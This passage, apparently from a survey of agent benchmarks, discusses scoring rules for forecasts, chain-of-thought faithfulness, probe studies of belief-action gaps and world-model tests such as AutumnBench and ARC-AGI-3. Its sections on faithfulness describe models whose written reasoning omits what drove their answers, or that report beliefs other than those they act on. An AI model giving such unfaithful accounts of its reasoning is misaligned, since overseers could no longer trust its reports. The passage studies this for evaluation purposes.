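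A subject might expect seven of the nine to cooperate and therefore intend to cooperate as first player. An honest guess of seven pays 15 if it is right, but only 10.4 if just two people cooperate, when the subject has probably lost money in the game as well. A guess of four pays 13.3 if seven cooperate and 14.3 if two do. Guessing four is therefore a kind of insurance, but it misrepresents the subject's belief.

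Blanco and colleagues propose paying for only one of the two tasks, chosen at random at the end. Subjects then never receive both payments, so they cannot use one to insure against a low payment on the other. When Blanco and colleagues compared this design with the usual one, they found no sign of hedging in either the guesses or the choices. In their later experiments, however, many subjects hedged when the opportunity was obvious and the incentive strong.

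The remedy would do little for a model trained to maximise its average combined score. Such a model has no incentive to hedge, because a loss in one run and an equal gain in another cancel out. If a developer rewarded it for either *A* or *λF*, chosen with equal probability, the average reward would be half of *A* + *λF*, so the same behaviour would maximise it, including the choice of the predictable supplier. The random choice would only make the training signal noisier. Language models might still hedge out of habits learned from human writing, and an experiment like the one by Blanco and colleagues could test this.

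Economists have also tried keeping the payment for beliefs small. This method does carry over to benchmarks, since a small *λ* gives an agent less reason to give up profit for predictability. In training, it also weakens the incentive to forecast well.

Hedging could return if the benchmark had a pass mark. An agent just above the mark would have an incentive to avoid risk, and one just below would have an incentive to take more. A leaderboard that rewards only first place also encourages gambling. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a series of coin flips. A hidden event, equally likely to go either way, determines whether every flip has a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of heads. A forecaster who honestly says 1/2 each time averages −0.69 nats per flip. One who always says 2/3 averages −0.64 if that guess is right and −0.87 if it is wrong. The honest forecaster has the best expected score, but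 in a long series will almost certainly lose to someone who guessed right.

Agents in a sequential benchmark would see the earlier flips and soon learn which way the coin was biased, so guessing would give them less of an advantage. Guessing would still help with hidden events that become apparent late. The best protection is to average scores over many runs with different hidden events, because an agent that guesses can't keep guessing right.

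### Which outcomes matter

A proper rule makes it worthwhile to answer a question honestly but doesn't say which questions to ask. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, start from a manager who must keep an old software system or install a new one. There are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Value to the manager | Probability with old system | Probability with new system |
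|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Meets target | 9 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Minor failure | 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Major failure | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

When the forecast lists all four outcomes separately, the old system is worth 7.6 and the new one 7.45, so the manager keeps the old one. If the forecast merges the first two outcomes into "success", and the manager values success at the average of 10 and 9, the old system is still worth more. If it also merges the two kinds of failure, the new system appears better, by 7.75 to 7.4. The manager could receive perfectly accurate probabilities of success and failure and still choose wrongly, because the new system's failures are mostly major.

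The expert knows which distinctions matter, but Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably get a single expert to report them if the rule has to work for every way the manager might decide. Sometimes a report with no distinctions is sufficient, so the rule must give it the top score. But the expert can submit the same report when it leaves out something important, and the manager can't tell the difference.

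Two experts can solve this. The first proposes a set of outcomes, and the second may split any of them. Both earn more for simpler sets, but if the second expert's extra detail changes the manager's decision, the first pays the second a large penalty. The first expert therefore does best by proposing the simplest set for which no extra detail would change the decision. In the software example, that set separates minor from major failures but merges the two kinds of success.

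Hudson and colleagues tried the idea on code. A model saw two solutions to a short programming problem and proposed tests. A weaker model, acting as the judge, saw only the tests and chose the better solution. Claude Opus 5 wrote almost 14 tests on average when simply asked for tests. Prompts that insisted on brevity reduced the average to just under 2, but made the tests less useful to the judge. Prompts that described the two-expert game and asked for the best first move led to more accurate decisions with fewer tests than the ordinary prompts did. Hudson and colleagues also trained eight open models on the game's rewards. Six came to use fewer tests, and accuracy stayed about the same for seven of the eight.

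The programming problems were short, and the prompted models only made the first move of the game, so the experiment is weak evidence about months of running a shop. The underlying test is still useful to benchmark designers. Before fixing a question, they can check whether splitting one of its outcomes would change the best action. "Will the supplier reply?" fails this test if an automatic reply is a reason to order from someone else and a personal reply is a reason to wait. The question should then have three answers: a personal reply, an automatic one, or none. Personal replies don't need to be split by tone if the best action is to wait either way.

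The right set of outcomes to forecast depends on the decision. If the agent has already placed a replacement order, none of these distinctions matters to it, and the two-expert game would leave it nothing to forecast. A benchmark meant to measure how the agent would do in another shop, with other suppliers and stakes, must have the agent forecast more than its next decision requires.

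## Whether the stated beliefs are the ones that drive the action

A proper scoring rule gives an agent a reason to state accurate probabilities but no reason to act on them. Suppose an agent waits a day whenever a delivery is late, out of habit. When asked for a forecast, it writes 0.70 for a delay and 0.30 for closure, then waits. The figures are sensible and fit the action, but the agent would have waited whatever it had written. Grading them would measure how well the agent estimates probabilities on request, but it wouldn't show why the agent waited. The same objection applies to STOCKTAKE's weekly rationales.

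Requiring the report before the action doesn't remove the problem, because a model can settle on an action before writing anything and then write a report that fits it. Studies of the reasoning that language models write before they answer give some idea of how often this happens.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

A common test adds a hint to a question, such as "the answer is probably C". If the model switches to C but its written reasoning justifies C on other grounds, the reasoning has left out what determined the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Chen and colleagues that models trained to reason by reinforcement learning mention their reliance on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites Boppana and colleagues' finding that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

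The same review of earlier work notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. A model that has to work out the product of two long numbers must write down the steps, and an error in one of them will make the answer wrong. If the model already recognises the answer, it can write any steps without changing that answer. On this evidence, a benchmark's designers would learn more from the beliefs an agent reports at difficult decisions than from those it reports at routine ones.

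*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), an attempt to measure faithfulness, complicates that advice. Across its models and datasets, reasoning was less faithful to the final answer when the model was less certain of that answer, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. Difficult decisions are often uncertain, and they are also where measuring an agent's beliefs would be most useful. Faithfulness was not consistently linked to correct answers, so a good result is no evidence that the agent reached it for the reasons it gave.

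### Beliefs, values and choices in a maze

These tests compare reasoning with a final answer. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks separately at what an agent believes, what it values and what it does. The agent, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a nine-by-nine maze drawn in text. At each step it wrote out its reasoning and moved left, right, up or down. It could always see the whole maze and whether it was holding the key, so any false belief was a misreading.

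To estimate the agent's beliefs, Okcu and colleagues used probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations (the numbers it computes internally) and predicts some fact about the situation. Here the probes predicted the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, which together gave a probability *q*(*s*) for each of 142 possible states. To estimate its values, the researchers used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a value *g* for each state that best accounts for the moves the agent actually made. If action *a* leads from state *s* to state *T*(*s*, *a*), the belief-action gap is

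$$R=\max_{a'}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

This is the expected value of the best action under the agent's own belief, minus the expected value of the action it took. In an example that Okcu and colleagues constructed, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47, although moving up has an expected value of 3.95, so the loss is 1.48. If the agent had known exactly where it was before choosing, it could have expected 5.34, which is 1.39 more than moving up. The two losses add up to 2.87.

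Over 3,194 decisions, Okcu and colleagues compared the agent's moves after reasoning with the moves it made when they forced it to answer immediately:

| Average over all decisions | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

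Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning brought the agent's actions closer to its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise. But part of the fall in the gap may result from how the gap is calculated. Suppose moving left is worth 2 more than moving right in the north room and 2 less in the south room, and the agent moves right. The gap is 2 if the decoded belief places the agent firmly in the north room, but 0 if the belief is split evenly between the rooms, because the advantages cancel. A more uncertain belief therefore tends to produce a smaller gap even when the action is the same. The total expected loss doesn't have this bias, and it fell by only 15 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for the gap. In states that were not used to train the probes, the total expected loss fell by 4 per cent.

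The estimates are also rough. In unfamiliar states, the inferred values predicted 45 per cent of the agent's moves after reasoning and 29 per cent without it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four moves. Some of the measured gap must come from errors in those values rather than from the agent ignoring its beliefs. The position probe identified the exact square 35 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13 per cent after. The agent may have become less sure of its position, or the activations just before a move may contain less information about position and more about the move.

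The timing of the choice bears more directly on belief reports. In each of 1,276 decisions, Okcu and colleagues cut the agent's reasoning short at up to 80 points and made it answer at once. They counted the choice as settled once the preferred move stopped changing. The median choice settled 49 per cent of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the agent also committed to its move explicitly in the text, and the forced answers had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words).

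The agent made its decision during the reasoning, not at the start. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, and the probability it gave to its eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. But a benchmark that collects beliefs at the end of the reasoning will usually collect them after the agent has chosen.

### Reporting a wall and walking into it

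Okcu and colleagues also asked the model directly about the maze, in separate queries. Three of the decisions they examined sent the agent into a wall, and in all three the model correctly answered that the way was blocked. The researchers picked these three cases because they were failures, so they can't show how common this is. The separate question may also have drawn out information that the agent hadn't used when it moved.

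In a larger set of reports, accuracy rarely changed when the agent's choice did. At many points in the reasoning, Okcu and colleagues asked whether there was a wall on each of the agent's four sides, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of any of the six answers changed along with it only 14 times. In 161 cases the agent switched from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of those all six answers stayed correct. This is weaker evidence that the stated beliefs don't drive the action than it seems, because the six facts don't determine the best move. The agent also has to work out a route, and it could have made its mistakes there. Adding the answers to a statistical model also improved its predictions of when the agent was about to abandon a good move.

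The same study gives the best evidence that what an agent writes can affect what it does. Okcu and colleagues gave the agent the maze from one decision and the beginning of its reasoning from another, which had ended in a different move. On average, the agent then gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that the transplanted reasoning had led to, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally chosen for that maze. Adding a single sentence was often enough to change the move. When the researchers added a remark that the agent's second choice was correct, the agent always switched if it had given its original move a probability below 0.7, and it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases even if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in about 10 per cent of cases.

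Editing the activations did much less. Okcu and colleagues edited them at a point in the network where a probe could measure fairly well how decided the agent was. Pushing the activations toward a chosen move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as a random push of equal size. Replacing the activations for the last twelve tokens with those from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8 per cent. Evidently, experimenters can't always use the information a probe finds to steer the agent.

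The written text therefore affects the agent's actions, but the inserted sentence named a move rather than a belief. The experiment does not show whether the agent would have changed course if the sentence had only described a wall on the agent's left.

### Models that know more than they report

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu found a wide gap between belief and action when models played games against an opponent. In the simplest game, the model and its opponent repeatedly choose between actions A and B, and the payoff depends on both choices. The opponent plays A and B in fixed proportions, which the model has to work out from earlier rounds. The researchers used probes to estimate the model's belief about those proportions and also asked the model to state it. The probe was more accurate than the model's statement in four of five tests across three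 kinds of game.

They then calculated what the models would have earned by playing the best response to the belief the probe had found. In about 95 per cent of games, this was more than the models earned. For Llama 3.1 70B, playing the best response would have achieved 96 per cent of the improvement available to a player who knew the opponent's true proportions. The models also failed to take full advantage of the beliefs they stated in words.

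One cause was a preference for the letter A. The models often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but they gave it a much lower probability when it was labelled B. Changing the labels confirmed that the letter mattered, not the order of the options. Even an honest and accurate report about the opponent would not reveal this preference.

A probe can overstate what a model has computed, because researchers train the probe on the true answers and it may do some of the inference itself. Sobotka and colleagues checked this by training similar probes on the raw history of the game. These probes estimated the opponent's proportions, which are close to a simple count of past moves, about as well, but were close to chance on quantities that take more calculation. The models also had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, unlike most current agents. With the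 newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

An agent can therefore get a poor forecast score because it reports its beliefs badly. Its stated forecast is also unreliable evidence of why it took a bad action, since it may have had a better estimate than the one it wrote down and acted on neither.

### Closer agreement in stronger models

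Stronger models look more consistent when the decision is simple. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields. For example, a model might read a patient's records and then give the probability of kidney disease, decide whether to order a test, or accept or refuse a bet at stated odds. They tried to explain all 16 answers with one number per case, which they treat as the model's underlying belief. For the most capable models, a belief inferred from the probability questions alone could predict the decisions, and a belief inferred from the decisions could predict the probabilities. These predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, while those for weaker models were much less accurate.

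Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a test of whether a stated belief leaves anything out. If *p* is the stated probability of a hidden fact *θ* and *a* is the agent's action, a complete report should satisfy

$$P(\theta\mid p,a)=P(\theta\mid p)$$

Once an evaluator knows the agent's stated forecast, the agent's action should give no further information about the truth. Suppose an agent gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of having a disease and treats half of them. If 45 per cent of the treated patients and 15 per cent of the untreated ones turn out to have it, the stated figure was right on average, but the agent could tell the groups apart and didn't include that difference in its forecasts.

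An agent that states random numbers and acts at random would pass this test. Yamin and colleagues therefore also require that, as the stated probability of disease rises, the agent shift toward actions that are more valuable when the disease is present. Neither test assumes anything about how the agent weighs a missed diagnosis against an unnecessary treatment. On four sets of medical cases, the models' actions contained information missing from their stated beliefs, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

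An agent can pass both tests even if its report has no effect on its action, because the report and the action may come from the same internal estimate. That may be good enough for someone deciding whether to use the agent, since the stated belief would still help predict what it will do in new cases. It isn't enough for a developer who hopes to improve the agent's decisions by correcting its reports. The evidence comes from single decisions with all the facts in the prompt, and an agent several thousand messages into running a shop may be less consistent. Researchers could apply the same tests there by pooling many runs of a simulator that records the hidden state.

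### When the question changes the player

A second objection to belief reports is that writing them may change how an agent acts. The maze agent was easily swayed by text in its own reasoning, so even a report that had nothing to do with an agent's original choice may affect its later choices. The benchmark would then not be measuring how the agent acts without reports.

Economists have studied both objections in people. Schotter and Trevino (2013), in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, review experiments in which subjects play a game and also state what they expect the other player to do. In a game with two actions, subjects chose the best response to their stated beliefs about 75 per cent of the time. In several games with three actions, they did so between 62 and 69 per cent of the time, though more often when they were nearly sure of what the other player would do. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker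 found weaker agreement in 14 games that subjects played once each. In most of these games, the beliefs that best explained the subjects' choices differed from the beliefs they stated. A language model that sometimes acts against its stated beliefs is therefore doing something people also do, even when they are paid for both their choices and their stated beliefs.

The evidence on whether asking players for their beliefs changes how they play is mixed. Three of the studies in the review found no effect. In experiments where people choose how much to pay into a common fund, Croson found that asking about beliefs reduced contributions, Gächter and Renner found that it raised them, and Wilcox and Feltovich found no difference. Rutström and Wilcox used a game in which one outcome paid one of the players 19 and no other outcome paid anyone more than 1. Rewarding that player's stated beliefs with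 a proper scoring rule changed how the player acted, while only asking what the opponent would do had no clear effect. Players who weren't asked needed about twenty rounds to become as accurate as the others were at the start.

Schotter and Trevino suggest that asking people for their beliefs mainly speeds up learning, although Gächter and Renner's result doesn't fit this well, because the effect they found grew over time. Faster learning needn't concern an economist interested in how people eventually play, but it should concern a benchmark designer. If an agent won't be asked for its beliefs once deployed, the benchmark should measure its early mistakes, and a question that prevents them makes the agent look better than it is.

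For language models, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, report a small test with the tiger problem. They gave GPT-4o different information before each move and played 40 games with each version:

| What the model saw | Games in which it found the treasure | Average extra listens | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest sound | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.00 |
| Its own written summary of its belief | 32 of 40 | 0 | −12.00 |
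| The exact posterior, from a separate program | 38 of 40 | 1.45 | 3.06 |

The model opened a door after a single sound in every game, whether or not it kept a written belief. One sound gives a confidence of only 0.85, so it should have listened again. When it was shown the 0.85 written out as a probability, it usually did.

The test is weak evidence that written beliefs don't matter. The scoring program recorded an even split as the written belief in every game, but it also entered an even split when it found no usable numbers, so the summaries may not have contained any probabilities. When Chattopadhayay and Halder reran the version with the exact posterior, it succeeded in 21 of 25 games (84 per cent), not far above the other versions' 80 per cent. In a larger task about attacking a computer network, the three versions' returns were too close to separate, and the version with the written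 summary had the highest average. The tiger test does suggest that a benchmark should never show an agent the reference posterior during a run, because a correct probability from outside can change the agent's decisions even when its own summary doesn't.

### Asking a copy

The simplest way to keep a question from affecting the agent is to ask a copy instead, as the Mafia experiments described earlier did. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) goes further and asks for the belief in a fresh conversation that contains the evidence but no actions or payoffs, so the model has no choice to justify. It asks five times and averages the answers.

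However, the copy may not hold the belief that the agent acted on. Smolin and Wilder had models reason about a case, then split them into branches and questioned each branch separately. The models' beliefs had changed meaningfully during the reasoning, so a copy that starts afresh can give a different answer from an agent that has already reasoned at length. Copying the agent just before it acts solves this but brings back the original problem, because by then the agent has usually chosen and the copy can adapt its account to the choice. A designer could question copies from several points in the reasoning and check whether the stated belief changed before the preferred action did. The extra queries would limit this to a sample of decisions.

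### Letting the agent act only on its report

A stricter remedy is to make the agent act on its reported belief without access to the history. Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *ABBEL* to save memory. At each step, the model reads its previous belief, its last action and the result, and writes a new belief in ordinary language. It then chooses an action from only the task instructions and the new belief, so it can't use anything from the history that the belief omits.

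Lidayan and colleagues tested three models on five tasks, including word and number puzzles and customer service. Success fell by up to 50 per cent for DeepSeek V3, 58 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and 17 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with the same models working from the full history. Some beliefs left out useful facts, and others contained errors, such as the assumption that a secret code couldn't repeat a digit, or memories of events that hadn't happened. The agents kept these mistakes until a new observation contradicted them, often after they had wasted too many turns.

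In a third version, the models wrote the same kind of belief but also kept the history. In the tasks with a large drop, they generally did better than the models that had only the belief. An agent that has both its report and the history can recover from a bad report by going back to the evidence, but then the report was not the whole basis of its action.

Training can narrow the loss. Lidayan and colleagues rewarded a model for beliefs from which it could reconstruct past information, and its shortfall in a collaborative coding task shrank from 21 to 8 per cent. In a number puzzle, a reward designed for that task eliminated the shortfall. The agents described earlier that write short claims labelled with their certainty also act without the full history. One model writes the claims and another uses them to choose actions. Training the two together improved average performance by 14.5 points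 with a 3-billion-parameter model and 5.3 points with a 4-billion-parameter one.

Using this remedy in a benchmark, however, would change what the benchmark tests. An agent that plans well from a full record but writes poor summaries would get a low score, even if nobody intends to have it act from summaries alone. The reports would also need checking, because an agent could write its decision into the report and then carry it out. Lidayan and colleagues tell their models not to mention future actions, but a belief such as "the situation clearly calls for a replacement order" would still reveal the decision. Even an agent that sees only its report could act out of habit, for example by waiting a day whenever a delivery is late or by preferring the letter A.

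### Changing the report or the evidence

A benchmark can test whether an agent's stated forecast drives its action by changing the forecast in saved copies of the agent. Suppose an emergency replacement order costs a shop an extra $40, and the shop will lose $100 in sales if its supplier has closed and the agent hasn't ordered. The agent should order if it thinks the probability of closure is above 0.40. It reports 0.30 and waits. The evaluator takes two copies, changes the reported figure to 0.20 in one and 0.60 in the other, and lets them continue. If the report drives the action, only the second copy will order.

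Either result could mislead. A copy that ignores the 0.60 may be acting on something other than its report, or it may have noticed that the emails in its context don't support the figure. A copy that follows the 0.60 may just be suggestible, like the maze agent that accepted an inserted remark over the map in front of it. That would show that a report *can* change the action, but not that the original report did. An agent is less likely to reject a small edit that is still plausible given the evidence, such as a change from 0.38 to 0.43. But the results of small edits are harder to interpret, because an agent near its threshold may change its decision even without the edit, so the evaluator would need many copies with and without it.

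The alternative is to change the evidence and let the agent write a new report. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test of this kind. The evaluator finds the factors the model called decisive, changes them in the prompt, and checks whether the model then behaves as its reasoning implied. Suppose an agent's stated reason for waiting is that the supplier has always replied within a day. The evaluator can rewrite the old emails so that replies took a week. The reported probability of closure should change, and if it crosses 0.40, so should the action. If the agent revises its report but keeps waiting, its stated reason was not enough to explain its action.

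The evaluator should also change details that the agent's report does not mention, such as the order of the options or the letters that label them. If the action changes while the reported beliefs stay the same, something outside the report is affecting the choice. This test would expose the preference for the letter A, which editing the probabilities might never reveal. However, it can only find influences that somebody thinks to test, and a long business simulation contains many details that could affect the choice.

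## Testing a world model without asking the agent to describe it

A benchmark can avoid these doubts by changing the task so that an agent does well only if its model of the world is right. The shop agent, for example, always refills its machine on Fridays and thinks customers come for the fresh stock. If the evaluator moves the refill to Wednesday and asks for just enough cans to last until Friday morning, the agent will order too many, whatever it would have written about its reasons.

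Warrier and colleagues turned this idea into a general procedure, WorldTest, and used it to build a benchmark called AutumnBench.

### WorldTest step by step

WorldTest is for questions about how an environment works as a whole, such as whether there is any route from one state to another, or what would happen if a rule changed. The record of a single run may not contain the answer. The test has six steps:

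1. The evaluator tells the agent what kind of test will follow, such as reaching a target, but not what the target is.
2. The agent explores the original environment for as long as it likes, with no goal or reward. It can reset the environment to its starting state at any time.
3. When the agent chooses to move on, the evaluator draws the details of the test and builds a *derived challenge environment*, a modified version of the original with an explicit objective.
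4. The agent uses what it has learned to form a policy for the challenge.
5. It acts in the challenge environment for a set number of steps.
6. The evaluator calculates a score from what the agent did and observed there.

In symbols, a type of test is a function

$$\tau:(\mathcal M,\xi)\mapsto(\mathcal M',R,H)$$

that takes the original environment *M* and the details of the test *ξ*, and returns the challenge environment *M′*, the scoring rule *R* and the number of steps *H*.

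Warrier and colleagues did not require agents to report what they had learned in a particular format. Requiring a program or causal graph would favor some agents and make it hard to compare machines with people, and free text would be impractical to grade automatically. They left rewards out of the exploration phase so that the agent would learn how the environment works, not just a routine that earns rewards.

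Step 1 slightly weakens that last safeguard, because an agent that knows it will have to reach a target can look for ways to move things around and ignore the rest of the environment.

### Three tasks in 43 small worlds

AutumnBench has 43 environments, each a grid of coloured cells between 3×3 and 25×25 in size. Some resemble board games or Atari games, and others imitate physical processes such as buoyancy or plant growth. Chance plays a part in 17 of them. The agent sees only the colours, while other variables, such as timers, stay hidden. Each environment comes with three tasks, which makes 129 problems:

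- In *masked-frame prediction*, the agent steps through a recorded run in which a mask covers part of the grid. It then chooses, from six options, what lies under the mask in the final frame.
- In *change detection*, one of the rules changes while the agent is acting. The agent has to notice this and pick the frame where the change first appeared.
- In *planning*, the agent has to make part of the grid match a target pattern.

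The researchers recruited 517 people and collected 20 human attempts at each problem. They also tested five language models from 2025 and later added Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives scores in per cent and includes an agent that acts at random for comparison.

| Agent | Overall | Masked frames | Change detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (80th percentile) | 90.2 | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9 | 44.2 | 19.8 | 55.8 |
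| o3 | 27.5 | 27.9 | 22.2 | 32.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6 | 30.2 | 9.5 | 34.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9 | 25.6 | 20.3 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4 | 25.6 | 11.6 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.7 | 19.5 | 7.7 | 20.9 |
| Random actions | – | 16.7 | – | 39.9 |

For each problem, Warrier and colleagues took the 80th percentile of the 20 human attempts, rather than a typical person's score, to offset the effect of people who made little effort. On a problem marked right or wrong, this gives full marks even if only five of the 20 succeed. If all 20 people guessed on a masked-frame problem, at least five would be right about 23 per cent of the time. Each model had one attempt. A fairer comparison would probably narrow the gap between people and models without closing it.

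Masked-frame prediction is effectively a forecast, because the agent must pick the outcome it expects, though it doesn't have to describe its model. But the agent never has to say how likely that outcome is, and the other two tasks don't measure this either. Each masked-frame problem has exactly one correct option, even in environments with chance. In change detection, a change counts only when the agent sees something that was impossible under the old rules. If the accuracy of the reports in the tiger game fell from 85 to 60 per cent, the change would never count, because every sequence of reports was already possible. AutumnBench would therefore have trouble distinguishing agents that differ only in their probabilities, though a designer could add threshold bets to do this.

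### Why the models did badly

Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap to exploration and belief updating. People triggered 92.5 per cent of an environment's rules at least once while exploring, compared with 69 to 83 per cent for the five original models. Each model tended to score higher in environments where it had triggered more of the rules, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.40. These correlations are modest, and simple environments may be easier both to explore and to score well in.

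People also repeated more of their earlier actions after a reset than the models did. On a scale where 1 means the actions before and after the reset were identical, people averaged 0.64 and the models between 0.19 and 0.36. Repeating a sequence with one small change is a good way to isolate the effect of that change.

The evidence on belief updating comes from the models' written notes. In one environment, a blue cell moves at random even when nobody presses a key. Claude 4 Sonnet pressed the arrow keys and concluded that the left arrow moves the cell right and the other three move it left. It credited its own actions with movement that would have happened anyway. Its notes on the exploration phase don't mention trying the "do nothing" action, which would have exposed the mistake. The researchers found that models often kept to the rules they had inferred during exploration, even after noticing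 that the test contradicted them.

The score would have recorded only whether Claude chose the right option, so the researchers had to learn what it believed from what was in effect an unscored report.

### Good scores without a model, and poor scores with one

The random agent in the table has no world model and no memory, yet it reached 39.9 per cent of the planning targets within 1,000 steps, more than any of the five original models. It succeeded every time in nine environments. A limit on the number of steps would remove much of this advantage.

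Change detection also gives credit for very little. If the change appears in frame *t*\* and the agent names a later frame *t*, its score is

$$\frac{1.377}{1-\frac{t}{t^*}\,e^{-t/t^*}}-1.178$$

An agent that names a frame twice as late as the right one gets 0.71, and one three times as late gets 0.44. The score never falls below about 0.20, however late the answer. The random agent triggered the change within 1,000 steps 80 per cent of the time. If it then named the last frame, it would average at least 16 per cent, which is higher than the scores of three models in the table.

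A poor score doesn't prove that the agent's model is wrong, either. Warrier and colleagues built an agent that could run the true simulator of each environment, and it still did worse than people on all three tasks. When planning, for example, it searched at most ten moves ahead. Lu and colleagues had the same difficulty interpreting transitions that failed their test.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a much larger test of action in unfamiliar environments. It consists of 135 handmade, turn-based games without instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and the goal. Agents earn credit for completing levels in few actions, compared with the median number that people needed. A random agent would get far less credit here than in AutumnBench's planning task.

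ARC-AGI-3 has no separate exploration phase or derived environment, but its later levels can serve a similar purpose by requiring parts of the rules that earlier levels didn't. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives an example. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions with a mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character. A benchmark that stopped there would have recorded a success and missed the error. The second level required the agent to match shapes and push them, and Opus 4.7 kept its theory about clicking and never recovered.

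Scores have risen fast. Every leading system scored below 1 per cent when the test came out in March 2026 (Buntz, 2026). By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, scores had reached 100 per cent for GPT-6.2, 99.09 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 for Claude Fable 5.2. Some smaller recent models still score very low, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82 per cent. AutumnBench's scores predate all of these models, so they are weak evidence of what the best agents can do now.

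The highest scores depend on what the agent can remember. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes a standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, from an adapted one, which preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. GPT-6.2 achieved its 100 per cent with the adapted one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two set-ups for an earlier model:

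| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard set-up (%) | Adapted set-up (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the adapted set-up than with maximum effort in the standard one. In experiments by Lidayan and colleagues, agents that had to act on their own written beliefs also did worse than agents with the full history. In both cases, the notes probably left out things the agent needed. The models in AutumnBench kept their full interaction history but not their earlier reasoning, so the set-up may have held them back too.

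### What a full score shows

Luck can't explain a score near 100 per cent. In the adapted set-up at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and ARC Prize ran it on games that are not public. An agent that does this must have an accurate model of whatever those levels require. Astra's notes, which describe the games as compact rules, support this. When the evaluators let it run code, it wrote a program for one maze game that checked its predictions against what it observed.

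A full score does not show whether an agent understands the parts of a game that no level uses. It is also weak evidence of whether the agent can judge probabilities, because the games contain no chance. Once the agent knows the rules, the right forecast for any move is 0 or 1. Gemini 4 Carbon's results suggest that running a shop is a different kind of task. The model scored 99.09 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 but earned only about a quarter of the estimated human potential on Vending-Bench 2.

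The score also doesn't show where the agent's model came from. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an experiment on the 25 public games in which Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 after learning from manuals that a GPT-5.6 agent had written. Gemini may well have understood the games, but it hadn't worked them out for itself. An evaluator who wants to measure discovery has to control what the agent knows beforehand.

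### Behavioural tests compared with required reports

Every altered environment adds the cost of design work and at least one more run. A simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 costs $476, so three altered versions would add about $1,400 per agent, while fifty belief reports would add fifty messages to a run of 3,000 or more. To shorten the altered tests, a designer could save the shop's state after ten months and run a single week under each new condition. Reports also become expensive if the evaluator wants to grade them against a reference posterior or check whether they drive the agent's actions.

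Changing the environment exposes an error in an agent's world model only if the change happens to make that error matter. A tester has to think of moving the refill to Wednesday, whereas an agent's report might mention the fresh-stock theory without anyone having anticipated it. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize had to read their reasoning to learn how their failures differed. Opus 4.7 settled on wrong theories and acted on them, while GPT-5.5 often came across the right idea but didn't commit to it.

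Even that diagnosis has a weakness, because it relies on different runs from those that produced GPT-5.5's official score. The model's normal runs returned no reasoning, so ARC Prize used a separate mode that encouraged it to describe its thinking. The adapted set-up raises a similar problem, because the evaluators can't see the reasoning it preserves. An agent's report of its reasoning is most useful here as a source of hypotheses about the failure, which the evaluator can test by altering the environment.

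Behavioural tests are harder to fake than an agent's own reports. A developer can train an agent to write better reports without improving its decisions, but an agent can't reach a target just by describing the route convincingly. Behavioural tests are still open to memorisation and to tricks such as naming the last frame. Keeping the test games secret helps prevent memorisation. One prize-winning entrant in ARC Prize's competition found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict leaderboard scores, so tuning an agent to those games may gain little.

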